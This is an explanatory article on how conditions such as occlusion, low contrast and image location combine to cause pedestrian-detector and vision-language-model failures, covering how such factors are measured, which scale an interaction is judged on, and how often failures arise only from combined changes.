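# How Semantic Factors Combine to Cause AI Perception Failures, and How to Rank the Factors Responsible

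## Semantic factors and how they are measured

Computer vision systems that find people and objects in camera images fail more often under some conditions than others. Engineers who test these systems, especially for automated driving, usually start from conditions that a person can name, such as a pedestrian standing partly behind a parked car, wearing a dark coat at dusk, or being far away. Several of these conditions often occur together. A detector may detect people behind parked cars and people in dark coats but still miss someone in a dark coat behind a parked car.

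Suppose a test set holds four groups of 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 95 of the fully visible, high-contrast pedestrians, 85 of the half-hidden, high-contrast ones, 88 of the fully visible, low-contrast ones, and 40 of the half-hidden, low-contrast ones. Reporting results by occlusion alone would give a detection rate of 62.5% for half-hidden pedestrians, which is far from the rate for either half-hidden group (85% at high contrast and 40% at low contrast).

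*Semantic factors* are properties of a scene or object that a person can name and that can vary, such as occlusion (something blocks the view of the object), contrast and location. A *level* is a value or range a factor can take, such as "half occluded". A *slice* is the subset of test data that shares stated levels of one or more factors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) defines slices with rules, for instance "gender = male and occlusion between 0.9 and 1.0". Without such a rule, one could collect all the errors into a subset with a 100% error rate and learn nothing from it.

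A *performance drop* is the difference in a stated measure between a slice or test condition and a stated reference. In the invented example, the drops relative to the first group are 10, 7 and 55 percentage points. Relative to the test-set average of 77%, the half-hidden people with good contrast show no drop. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the average as their reference, and in most of their experiments they count a slice as weak only if its error rate is at least 1.5 times the average.

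### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and attaches a confidence score to each box. To decide whether a box is right, evaluators compare it with a box that marks the true position of the object. *Intersection-over-union* (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover between them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Under the rule that Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, set out, a pedestrian counts as found if some detection overlaps the true box with an IoU above 0.5 and overlaps no other pedestrian's box more. A found pedestrian is a true positive and a missed one a false negative. A detection that matches nobody, or that duplicates a better match, is a false positive. Two measures follow:

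recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The miss rate is one minus recall. An evaluator calculates the recall of a slice by counting the hits and misses inside it.

Both measures depend on the confidence score below which the evaluator discards a detection. Lowering that threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Pedestrian benchmarks therefore often report a log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine fixed false-alarm rates from 0.01 to 1 per image. Feifel and colleagues list published log-average miss rates for CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes. One detector, CSP, has a rate of 7.3% for pedestrians who are at least 90% visible, 10.4% for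 those between 65% and 90% visible, and 49.3% for the rest.

The IoU rule can contribute to such a drop. In CityPersons, the true box covers the whole person, including any hidden parts. A detector that draws a perfect box around the visible half of a half-hidden pedestrian gets an IoU of exactly 0.5. The rule requires an IoU above 0.5, so the pedestrian counts as missed.

For semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, evaluators can score each person by the IoU of that person's pixels. This measures how well the model outlined the person, whereas recall measures only whether the model found them.

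### One name, several measurements

Occlusion sounds like a single quantity, and most formulas for it do compare the same two areas:

hidden share = 1 − (visible area / full area)

*Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022), which compares 21 factors, defines "occlusion ratio" as visible area divided by full area. A ratio of 0.8 therefore means that 20% of the person is hidden. CityPersons uses the same definition.

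Evaluators also have to choose whether to measure area with boxes or by counting pixels. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues describe the CityPersons procedure in *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification using Keypoint Detection and 2D Body Surface Area*. An annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, guessing either end if it is out of sight. The full-body box gets a fixed width of 0.41 times its height, and the annotator draws a second box around the visible part. A lamp post across someone's waist barely changes the second box, since the head and feet still show on either side of it, but it would lower a count of visible pixels. Feifel and colleagues divide the person's visible pixels by the area of the full box. This gives lower values throughout, because even a person in full view does not fill a rectangle. They treat anyone below 0.6 as possibly occluded,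 then classify the occlusion by its cause. Among the occluded pedestrians in the CityPersons validation set, they count 364 behind objects or cut off by the image edge, 438 behind other people, and 130 in an ambiguous group with both.

Gilroy and colleagues prefer to measure occlusion as the share of a person's body surface that is hidden. They adapt emergency doctors' rule for estimating burns, which gives the head 9% of the body, the upper torso 18%, each leg 18% and so on. A second model detects which joints and facial features are visible. This method counts an arm behind the person's own back as hidden, which the usual annotations leave out. On 200 images, its estimates followed the share measured pixel by pixel more closely than the CityPersons method's did.

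Many datasets reduce all this to two or three labels, and the cut-offs differ between datasets. The last column shows the label each dataset gives a pedestrian who is 38% hidden.

| Dataset | Categories, by share hidden | Label at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | low below 40%, partial 40–80%, heavy above 80% | low |
| Daimler Tsinghua | low below 10%, partial 10–40%, heavy 41–80% | partial |
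| Multispectral Pedestrian | partial up to 50%, heavy above 50% | partial |
| CityPersons | partial up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | heavy |
| Caltech Pedestrian | partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | heavy |
| KITTI | "fully visible", "partially occluded", "difficult to see" | up to the annotator |

Broad labels also make it hard to see where a detector starts to fail. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) tested seven detectors on 820 pedestrians, grouped into ten-point bands from 0 to 99% hidden. In general, the number of people detected fell markedly only beyond 50%, though RetinaNet's decline began at about 30%. A "heavy" category running from 35% to 80% therefore combines people whom most of these detectors handle well with people they often miss.

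Contrast is worse, if anything. Bayzidi and colleagues compute it from the grey values inside the pedestrian's box:

contrast = σ / 128

Here σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A uniform patch scores 0, and a patch that is half pure black and half pure white scores almost 1. The formula measures variation within the box, so a person in a striped jacket in front of a striped awning scores high but may still be hard to pick out. The same paper therefore adds "contrast to background", the absolute difference between the contrast of the person and the contrast of the surroundings. Because this compares two spreads, regardless of which side is brighter, a uniformly black figure against a uniformly white wall would score close to zero, although most people would call that the strongest contrast possible. A third measure from the paper, boundary edge strength,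 averages how sharply the image changes in a narrow band around the person's outline, and comes closest to the everyday idea of someone blending into the background.

"Location" can mean the position in the image, the distance from the camera or the kind of place where the person stands. *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations* (Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila, 2021) placed one simulated pedestrian at positions from 6 metres left of the car to 7 metres right of it and from 10 to 35 metres ahead. As expected, IoU was higher near the car and near the centre, but the pattern was lopsided because IoU fell from 6 metres to the right onwards. The pedestrian there was standing on grass, while the training images showed people mostly on pavements and crossings. The paper offers the grass only as a possible explanation, since its map of "location" combined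 sideways position, distance and ground surface.

*From Evaluation to Verification* (Lyssenko, 2021) reports that IoU fell linearly with distance in a simulator. Studies measure distance in different ways. Bayzidi and colleagues take it in metres from lidar, a laser range sensor. Feifel and colleagues infer it from the height of the bounding box, reasoning that a 1.7-metre person is about 190 pixels tall at 22 metres, their estimate of the stopping distance at 30 km/h. By that rule, a child half as tall would count as near only within 11 metres.

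### Where the labels come from

Human annotators can judge almost any factor, but this takes too much time and money for most large datasets. Annotators also guess, as with the hidden feet in CityPersons, and they disagree, even over who has "pale skin" in close-up portraits of celebrities.

Image processing removes the disagreement for factors that have a formula, such as brightness, contrast and edge strength. It does not help much with factors that lack one, such as fog and lens flare. Bayzidi and colleagues could not readily quantify these two in real photographs and took them from synthetic data. A bounding box also contains some background, which affects any value computed from it. *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (Lyssenko, 2021) found that distances were less precise when taken from boxes than from each person's own pixels, particularly in crowds.

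Researchers can use image processing to set a factor's level instead of measuring it. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 kinds of corruption at five severities to each of ten clean driving clips, producing 600 altered clips aligned pixel for pixel with their originals. The severity is known exactly, but the artificial corruption may not resemble the real condition.

Simulated data can have missing labels, even though the simulator knows where every object is and what it looks like. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila added a sensor to the open-source driving simulator CARLA. It sends out 200,000 rays per scene and records which pedestrians they hit. The rays can miss a pedestrian with only a few visible pixels, who then gets no label. These are the most heavily occluded pedestrians, so they matter most to a study of occlusion. Overlapping pedestrians can also corrupt the IoU computed for each one. A weakness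 found on simulated pedestrians may not carry over to real ones.

The cheapest way to label images with semantic factors is to use another model. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, can score how well a sentence such as "a photo of a young person" fits a picture. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani et al., 2023) tested it as a labeller. CLIP got gender right for 99% of celebrity portraits but only 71% of simulated pedestrians. For the same pedestrians, it got shirt colour right 45% of the time and trouser colour 17%. The two colour predictions correlated at 0.90, so CLIP had apparently picked up the dominant colour of the picture and used it for both garments. It did better on real pedestrians, with 92% for gender and 48% for trouser colour in one set, but that set had only 60 images and the human judges may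 have been lenient.

Wrong labels do more than add noise, because they can hide a weak slice. If only a fraction *p* of the images labelled as members really belong, then

observed error = *p* × (error among true members) + (1 − *p*) × (error among outsiders)

and outsiders whom the tested model handles well pull the figure down. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues show this with an image classifier that should have recognised celebrities as persons and tended to stumble over hats. By the dataset's own annotations, the error rate for women in hats was 69% over 2,947 images. CLIP put 7,393 images into that slice, so at most 40% of them could have belonged there, and the observed error rate was 38%. A correction based on estimated label quality brought it back to 61%. The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, and the authors found that this does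 not always hold. It would be surprising if it did, since darkness and occlusion make life hard for both.

Labeling errors affect combinations of factors more than single factors. If two labels are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, only 64% of the images that carry both labels actually show both factors.

### Why recall is the usual measure

An evaluator can look up how hidden or distant a missed pedestrian was, but a false positive has no real object to measure. If a detector reports a person where there is only a hedge, there is no occlusion level to record. Precision can't be calculated for each level of a factor unless false positives can be assigned to levels, so Bayzidi and colleagues use only recall for factors that belong to an object. They also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for factors that belong to the whole image, such as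 fog, because a false positive then has the same level as its image. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues leave out false positives because describing them would take a vocabulary for nearly everything else that can appear in a street.

Recall does not count false alarms. In the occlusion tests by Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, a fast detector called SSD still detected heavily occluded people, but it produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage design. For one partly hidden pedestrian, it returned 84 boxes, only one of which was correct. Recall alone would make such a detector look better than it is, so detectors' recall should be compared at the same false alarm rate. Feifel and colleagues recover part of the missing information by separating false alarms close to a real pedestrian from "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian and so still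 cannot be assigned an occlusion level.

Even with good labels and a suitable measure, a table of recall by factor does not show what caused a miss. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues point out that pedestrians in existing benchmarks are often small, distant and badly lit as well as partly hidden, so nobody can attribute a miss to occlusion with certainty. Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* likewise notes that low performance along one factor may come from an interplay of several, "for example location + contrast + occlusion", and proposes an "importance matrix" of the factors as future work. The remaining questions are whether the factors interact, so that a combination lowers performance by more or less than the separate losses would suggest, and which factors matter most.

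## What it means for two factors to interact

Two factors *interact* when their joint effect differs from what we would predict from their separate effects. There is more than one sensible way to make that prediction. We can compare them using the invented miss rates below, which cover every combination of occlusion (O), low contrast (C) and a location at the edge of the image (L). For now, we assume that the eight groups of pedestrians are the same size and otherwise alike.

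| Factors present | none | O | C | L | OC | OL | CL | OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (%) | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 40 | 14 | 10 | 48 |

Occlusion alone adds 6 percentage points to the baseline miss rate of 4%, and low contrast alone adds 4. Adding both drops to the baseline predicts a miss rate of 4 + 6 + 4 = 14% for pedestrians with both. On this scale the interaction is the gap between the observed rate and that prediction:

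interaction = OC − O − C + none = 40 − 10 − 8 + 4 = 26 points

Multiplying recalls gives a slightly different prediction. Occlusion lowers recall from 96% to 90%, so the detector keeps 90/96 of the people it would otherwise find. Low contrast leaves it with 92/96 of them. If each factor takes its share regardless of the other, then

recall for OC = 0.96 × (0.90 / 0.96) × (0.92 / 0.96) = 0.8625

which is a miss rate of 13.8%.

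Statisticians often work with odds, here the number of misses per hit. The baseline odds are 4/96, or about 0.042. Occlusion multiplies them by 2.67 and low contrast by 2.09. Applying both multipliers gives odds of 0.232, which is a miss rate of 0.232 / 1.232, or 18.8%.

The observed 40% is far above all three predictions, so occlusion and low contrast interact whichever prediction is used. The results for the other two pairs are less clear.

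| Pair | Observed | Added drops | Multiplied recalls | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC | 40 | 14 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| OL | 14 | 12 | 11.9 | 14.5 |
| CL | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 11.8 |

The detector misses 14% of occluded pedestrians at the image edge. That is more than we would expect from adding the two factors' separate effects, but slightly less than we would expect from multiplying their effects on the odds. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report either that the factors make each other worse or that they partly offset each other. For low contrast and edge location, the combined drop equals the sum of the separate drops, so these factors don't interact on the additive scale, but they do on the other two.

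Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, written for epidemiologists, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. A reader who is told that two factors interact, but not on which scale, therefore learns only that both matter. The sign of the interaction can also change with the scale in real data. In one dataset they discuss, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the effects predicts 1.5% for people with both, and multiplying the odds predicts about 5.5%, so the interaction is positive on the first scale and negative on the second.

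### Choosing a scale

The added scale is the right one for working out how many people a change would help. Suppose better headlights could turn low contrast into high contrast. They would prevent 30 misses for every 100 occluded pedestrians, but only 4 for every 100 fully visible ones. Ratios can suggest the wrong group to prioritize, as the asbestos figures show. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by only 4.7, yet removing it from smokers' homes would prevent about six times as many cancers per person as removing it from non-smokers' homes.

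If an evaluator tests the same pedestrians under every condition, as a simulator allows, subtraction also shows how the factors affect individual pedestrians. The detector misses 10% of them under occlusion alone, 8% under low contrast alone, and 40% under both. At most 18% are missed under one or both of the single conditions, so the detector must find at least 22% under either condition alone but miss them when the two are combined.

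The exact number requires matching each pedestrian's results across conditions, because averages do not determine it. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, illustrates this with four questions. Suppose two models both answer questions 1 and 2 correctly when the image is altered, and questions 1 and 3 when the wording is altered. With both alterations, one model might get 1 and 3 right and the other 2 and 3. Both score 50%, but only the second fails on question 1, the only question both models answered correctly under each alteration alone.

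Multiplying recalls makes sense when each factor affects a separate step that a detection must pass. Some detectors first propose regions of the image and then classify them. If occlusion affected only the proposals and low contrast affected only the classification, a pedestrian would have to pass both steps to be detected, and the recalls would multiply. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) defines independence this way. In its example, success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 under two separate alterations predict 0.72 under both, and a statistical test can check that prediction. The example does not divide by the success rate on unaltered images. For the invented detector, skipping that division would count the baseline misses twice, so 0.90 × 0.92 would predict 17.2% misses instead of 13.8%.

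A different calculation multiplies *failure* rates. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends it when an early cause creates a vulnerable group and a later cause acts on that group. For occlusion and low contrast together, it would predict a failure rate of 4 × (10/4) × (8/4) = 20%.

Working with odds keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, while adding can push them above 100%. For example, two factors that each raised the miss rate from 4% to 60% would together give a prediction of 116%. Odds are also convenient because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses them. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that this convenience explains most of their popularity. They cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed interaction and only one reported it on the added scale. They advise reporting both scales.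 For a safety test, the added scale should come first, since each extra percentage point means one more person missed in every hundred.

All of these scales keep the miss rates in the same order and change only the distances between them. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, compare this to a car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal steps in speed, but over 100 km the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. A change of scale can remove many interactions. If we place the seven different miss rates in the invented table (4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 40 and 48%) at equal steps from 0 to 6, edge location adds one step, low contrast two and occlusion three. Every combination then adds exactly the sum of its parts, so even the 26-point interaction disappears.

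In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) worked out which interactions remain under every such rescaling. If we know only that a higher hit rate reflects more of some underlying quantity, we can safely interpret only a *crossover* interaction, in which one factor's effect vanishes or changes direction depending on the other factor. Occlusion and low contrast do not cross over, because each always lowers the hit rate.

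That is a good reason for caution about what goes on inside a detector, but not for dismissing the 40%, because changing the scale doesn't change how often pedestrians are hit. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can understand, and against accepting only crossovers as real, since that would overlook important cases.

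### An interaction that becomes a single factor

A *main effect* is the change in performance due to one factor, averaged over the levels of the others. In the invented example, occlusion raises the miss rate by 6 points when it is the only factor, by 8 at the image edge, by 32 at low contrast, and by 38 when the object is both at the edge and at low contrast. Its main effect is the average of these four increases, 21 points, although it adds only 6 on its own. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, warn that even small interactions can substantially distort such averages.

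An average can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians whose clothing differs in brightness from the background and 30% of those whose clothing matches it:

| Miss rate (%) | Dark background | Light background |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing | 30 | 10 |
| Light clothing | 10 | 30 |

With equal numbers in the four groups, the miss rate is 20% for dark clothing, light clothing, dark backgrounds and light backgrounds, so neither factor has a main effect. An evaluator who looked at clothing and background separately would conclude that neither matters, even though wearing the wrong shade for the background triples the risk of a miss.

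This is a crossover interaction because dark clothing hurts detection on one background and helps on the other. No change of scale can remove it, but a change of factors can. If we replace clothing and background with a single factor, contrast, and label each pedestrian "matching" or "different", the table reduces to one main effect of 20 points. Berrington de González and Cox note more generally that two measured quantities may be only coordinates, and that other coordinates may be easier to interpret. Two teams testing the same detector on the same images could therefore report either an interaction or a single factor, depending on how they define the factors.

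Recoding works this neatly only because the invented table is symmetrical. If the detector missed 40% of dark coats on dark backgrounds and 20% of light coats on light ones, contrast would explain most of the pattern, but clothing colour would still matter when coat and background matched.

The clothing example also shows how much a single-factor result depends on the make-up of the test set. If 80% of the backgrounds were dark for both kinds of clothing, the miss rate would be 26% for dark clothing and 14% for light clothing, so dark clothing would appear to increase misses. In a test set with mostly light backgrounds, it would appear to reduce them.

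### Correlation, confounding, floors and ceilings

Factors that often occur together in the data are *correlated*, but they interact only if the effect of one on performance depends on the other. In the street-scene dataset KITTI, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) found that occluded pedestrians stood 16.9 metres away on average and fully visible ones 13.2 metres. This does not show whether occlusion reduces performance more at a distance. In the first invented table, occlusion and contrast interact strongly even though the equal groups make them uncorrelated.

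Correlation between factors causes *confounding*, in which one factor appears to cause a drop because it often occurs with another factor that does. Low contrast and edge location do not interact on the added scale, because edge location raises the miss rate by 2 points at either level of contrast. Suppose that 80% of the pedestrians at the edge have low contrast, compared with 20% of the others. The miss rate is then 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2% at the edge and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8% elsewhere. Edge location seems to raise the miss rate by 4.4 points, more than twice its real effect, even though the two factors do not interact. Comparing pedestrians with the same contrast removes the error.

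Confounding can also look like an interaction. If the occluded, low-contrast pedestrians in a real test set were also unusually far away, distance might account for part of their 40% miss rate.

A different problem arises when the failure rate is already close to 100%. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. It failed 85% of the time with altered lighting and 96% of the time with an altered camera view. Because it cannot fail more than 100% of the time with both, the interaction on the added scale is almost certain to be negative. When both are altered, correcting only the lighting leaves a failure rate of 96%, an improvement of at most 4 points. Correcting only the view leaves a rate of 85%, an improvement of at most 15. Each problem therefore looks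 minor while the other remains, although either alone makes the model fail most of the time. For several pairs of alterations, the risk model that Sobolewski and colleagues trained predicted a much larger benefit from removing both than from the two separate removals added together.

The same limit applies when a model is already weak on undamaged inputs. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) measured how 12 kinds of image damage affected 23 models that answer questions about videos. For all 12, the average loss in accuracy was smallest on the questions that require the most reasoning. But the models were also less accurate on those questions when the videos were clean, so they had less accuracy to lose. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that harder reasoning protects a model against blur.

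Wagenmakers and colleagues regard such floors and ceilings as the most visible case of the general problem with scales. Researchers tend to notice when a score is stuck near 0 or 100%, but equal differences in score can also mean different things in the middle of the range.

### Three factors at once

A *three-way interaction* is the part of a joint effect that remains after accounting for all the separate effects and pair interactions. On the added scale, the invented table gives a baseline of 4%, separate effects of 6, 4 and 2 points, and pair interactions of 26 points for OC, 2 for OL and 0 for CL, which add up to 44%. The detector misses 48% of pedestrians with all three factors, so the three-way interaction is 4 points.

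The interaction between occlusion and low contrast is 48 − 14 − 10 + 6 = 30 points at the image edge and 26 points elsewhere, so the third factor changes how strongly the first two interact.

The three separate effects alone would have predicted 16% for the triple, leaving a gap of 32 points that comes mostly from one pair. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a real example from a study of oral cancer in Indian men. Smoking, chewing tobacco and drinking together multiplied the odds of cancer by 16.3, whereas multiplying the three separate effects predicts 58.1. Much of the shortfall came from smoking and chewing, which together multiplied the odds by 8.5 instead of the expected 22.7. Including all the pairs lowers the prediction to 17.1, so there is hardly any three-way interaction on the odds scale.

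These calculations describe departures from a sum or a product. Sometimes a simpler description fits, in which the detector works about equally well everywhere except where two conditions meet. Geneticists call a model of this kind *epistasis*. With only 100 pedestrians per group, miss rates of 4, 8 and 10% could easily come from one common rate. The four groups away from the image edge (none, O, C and OC) would then fit the statement "the detector fails on occluded, low-contrast pedestrians", with no separate effects of occlusion or low contrast.

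### Why a combination fails when its parts do not

Two factors can together cause a miss even if neither changes how much the other lowers the detector's confidence score. A detector discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, and each pedestrian's score has some margin above it. Suppose that edge location lowers every score by one unit, low contrast by two and occlusion by three. A pedestrian with a margin of 4.5 units is still detected under occlusion or low contrast alone, but is missed when the two combine to remove five units. If 26% of pedestrians have margins between four and five units, the miss rate jumps from 14% to 40% as the loss grows from four units to five. The confidence score would then be the equal-step scale that made every interaction disappear.

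To test this explanation, an evaluator has to record scores as well as hits and misses, and check whether the drops in score add up. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) did so for vision-language models, which take an image and a text as input. They altered each input separately, confirmed that the model still answered correctly, and then combined the alterations. In one case they changed the shading of some donuts and reworded a question about their colour. The model answered "brown" after either change alone and "yellow" after both. An automated judge checked that the correct answer had stayed the same.

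For six fine-tuned models, they then measured the margin by which a model preferred a correct answer to the wrong answer it gave on the combined input:

margin = log-probability of the best correct answer − log-probability of the wrong answer

predicted joint margin = margin with altered image + margin with altered text − margin with neither

If the predicted margin is zero or negative, the two separate effects are enough to explain the failure. This was true of 83.5% of the 84,768 classifiable joint failures. In the other 16.5%, the predicted margin still favoured a correct answer, but the model failed. That share ranged from 13.8% to 22.6% across the models and tasks. Typically, the joint margin was slightly higher than predicted, so the two effects overlapped a little instead of reinforcing each other.

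This is good evidence that threshold crossing is common, but the 83.5% may not hold for occlusion and contrast. Duan and colleagues altered two separate inputs, whereas occlusion and low contrast act on the same few pixels and can interfere with each other more easily.

One of Wan and Wang's cases also fits the simplest threshold explanation poorly. A model correctly answered "Black" when given either slight blur or mild character errors in the question, but answered "Brown" when given both. It was correct again when both were at their strongest settings. A loss that grows steadily with severity could not produce this pattern. However, their stronger text edits can fall on different letters, so the strongest version is not simply the mild one with more damage.

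When two factors together lower scores by more than the sum of their separate drops, one may be removing evidence that the detector needs because of the other. At high contrast, a detector may need to see only a pedestrian's head and shoulders. A dark coat at dusk blurs that outline, so the detector depends on the legs, which a parked car then hides. Some body parts do seem to matter more for detection than others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors and found an average gap in detection of 21.1 points when lower-body joints were hidden, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These figures support only part of the explanation, because they cover only occlusion and because people with hidden legs often stand behind cars that hide several joints at once.

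Researchers could test the rest in a simulator by hiding the same share of the body in different places, at high and at low contrast. The interaction should be largest when the hidden part is the one that would otherwise still stand out at low contrast. If so, a measure such as the length of clearly visible outline might predict misses better than occlusion and contrast do separately, and the interaction would again become a single factor.

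Evaluators should also check the images themselves, because two conditions can interact before a model processes the image. *Beyond Additive Composition* (2026) added artificial darkness and snow to 200 clean images. Raising the strength of one condition from 0.3 to 0.5 changed the images by markedly different amounts depending on the strength of the other. The same increase in a severity setting therefore does not always change the model's input by the same amount.

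The remaining possible explanation is that the combination is rare in the training data. A detector may have been trained on thousands of images of half-hidden people and thousands of people in poor light, but almost none of half-hidden people in poor light. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) report in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that many plausible pairings of adjective and noun, such as "melted" and "apple", are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images.

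To find out whether such gaps matter, Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures that varied in two properties, such as colour and shape. With four values of each, there are 16 combinations. A training set might contain eight of them, with each colour and each shape in two of the eight, and the test would use the other eight. Results on the unseen combinations improved when the training set covered more values and more combinations, but not when it only had more images of the same combinations. Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough for perfect results if the model represents each combination as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Existing models such as CLIP did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

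Two studies of other kinds of model had similar results. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that image generators benefited more from covering additional combinations than from extra images of each. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), coverage of every pair of instruction factors helped explain success on new instructions, beyond what the size of the training set explained. None of this evidence involves occlusion, which, unlike colour and shape, destroys information. A detector cannot find a pedestrian whose visible pixels match the wall behind, however much it is trained.

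Retraining can help show whether a detector misses pedestrians who are both occluded and low in contrast because its training data had few such examples or because the image no longer contains enough evidence to detect them. One copy of the detector gets additional images of pedestrians with both problems. Another gets the same number of additional images, half showing only occlusion and half showing only low contrast. If rarity was the cause, the first copy should miss far fewer pedestrians with both problems than the second. If both copies still miss them, the evidence is probably missing from the image, and asking people to find the same pedestrians would help test this explanation.

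## How often failures come from combinations

To count the failures that come from combinations, an evaluator has to test the same inputs under each condition alone and then under both. Wan and Wang did this in M³-Test for four models that answer questions about pictures: BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They combined damage to the picture with damage to the wording of the question, such as a blurred photo with a mistyped question, rather than combining two visual factors.

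The test uses 1,500 questions from three public datasets. Wan and Wang altered the pictures in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and the questions in five ways (typos, hits on neighbouring keys, misread characters such as "3" for "e", spacing and punctuation changes, and stray capitals), each at four strengths. Each question therefore has 20 versions with only the picture altered, 20 with only the text altered, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both altered. Including the unaltered version, each model answered every question 441 times, for a total of about 2.6 million answers across the four models.

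The changes lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy only slightly, from 71.5% when nothing was altered to 69.4% with one change and 67.3% with two. The model answered 540 questions correctly in the unaltered version and in all 40 single-change tests, but it failed at least one test that combined changes on 155 of them (28.7%). Qwen3-VL did so on 170 of the 658 questions that met the same condition (25.8%).

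In the same groups of questions, fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers were wrong. This figure is smaller than the previous one because it counts answers rather than questions. Qwen2.5-VL gave 540 × 400 = 216,000 joint answers, of which 1,111 (0.5%) were wrong. Those errors were spread over 155 of the 540 questions, about seven each on average, so the model still answered the affected questions correctly in about 98% of their joint tests. The share of wrong answers is the relevant risk for someone who sends one damaged request, while an engineer who has to promise that the model will answer a question correctly under all 400 combinations needs the share of questions affected.

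Neither figure includes the questions that a single change was enough to break. The accuracies and group sizes that Wan and Wang report allow a fuller count:

| Model | Correct when unaltered | Failed a single-change test | Failed only joint tests | Failed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 620 | 475 | 89 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1,037 | 487 | 117 | 433 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1,072 | 532 | 155 | 385 |
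| Qwen3-VL | 1,134 | 476 | 170 | 488 |

Of the questions that broke under some change, between 16% (BLIP-2) and 26% (Qwen3-VL) broke only when changes were combined. The rest broke under a single change, although far fewer tests used single changes.

### Noise, grading errors and 400 chances to fail

With 400 joint tests per question, some failures would turn up even if combining changes made no difference. If each test failed at random with a probability of just 0.085%, then

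chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 0.00085)^400 ≈ 29%

which is the share observed for Qwen2.5-VL. Random failures would be thinly scattered, however. Wan and Wang calculated that at this rate only 4.6% of the questions would fail twice or more, whereas 21.9% did. The failures therefore cluster on particular questions. That rules out evenly spread noise, but some questions might simply be borderline, so that the model's answer changes from run to run.

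To check whether these failures were random slips, Wan and Wang re-ran every joint failure of the two Qwen models on those questions. About 90% failed again, whereas hardly any would have if the failures had been random. For 148 of the 155 affected Qwen2.5-VL questions and 157 of the 170 Qwen3-VL ones, at least one failure recurred while the unaltered and single-change answers stayed correct. Counting only these questions would lower the affected shares slightly, to 27% for Qwen2.5-VL and 24% for Qwen3-VL.

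They also re-ran an equal number of joint tests that the models had passed, taken from the same questions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 0.27% of these and Qwen3-VL failed 0.64%. These low rates are weak evidence against noise, although Wan and Wang cite them as such, because they are about as high as the failure rates that noise would have to explain (0.51% and 0.42%). A random flip rate of 0.27% would give 66% of questions at least one failure in 400 tests. The evidence against noise is that the failures recur. The flip rate is probably lower among questions that never failed, but Wan and Wang did not re-run those, so a second full run might add some of them to the affected group.

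Re-running cannot expose grading errors, because the grader is likely to repeat them. A small language model graded every answer that did not exactly match a reference answer. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures, each the only joint failure a model had on that question, and upheld 57 (80%). In four cases the grader should have accepted the answer, and the other ten involved unclear references or problems with the input. Even if every question with a single failure were dropped, 21.9% of the Qwen2.5-VL questions and 20.4% of the Qwen3-VL questions would remain. The review did not cover questions with several failures. Some of those failures could still be grading errors, since a grader that rejects a valid synonym once will probably reject it each time.

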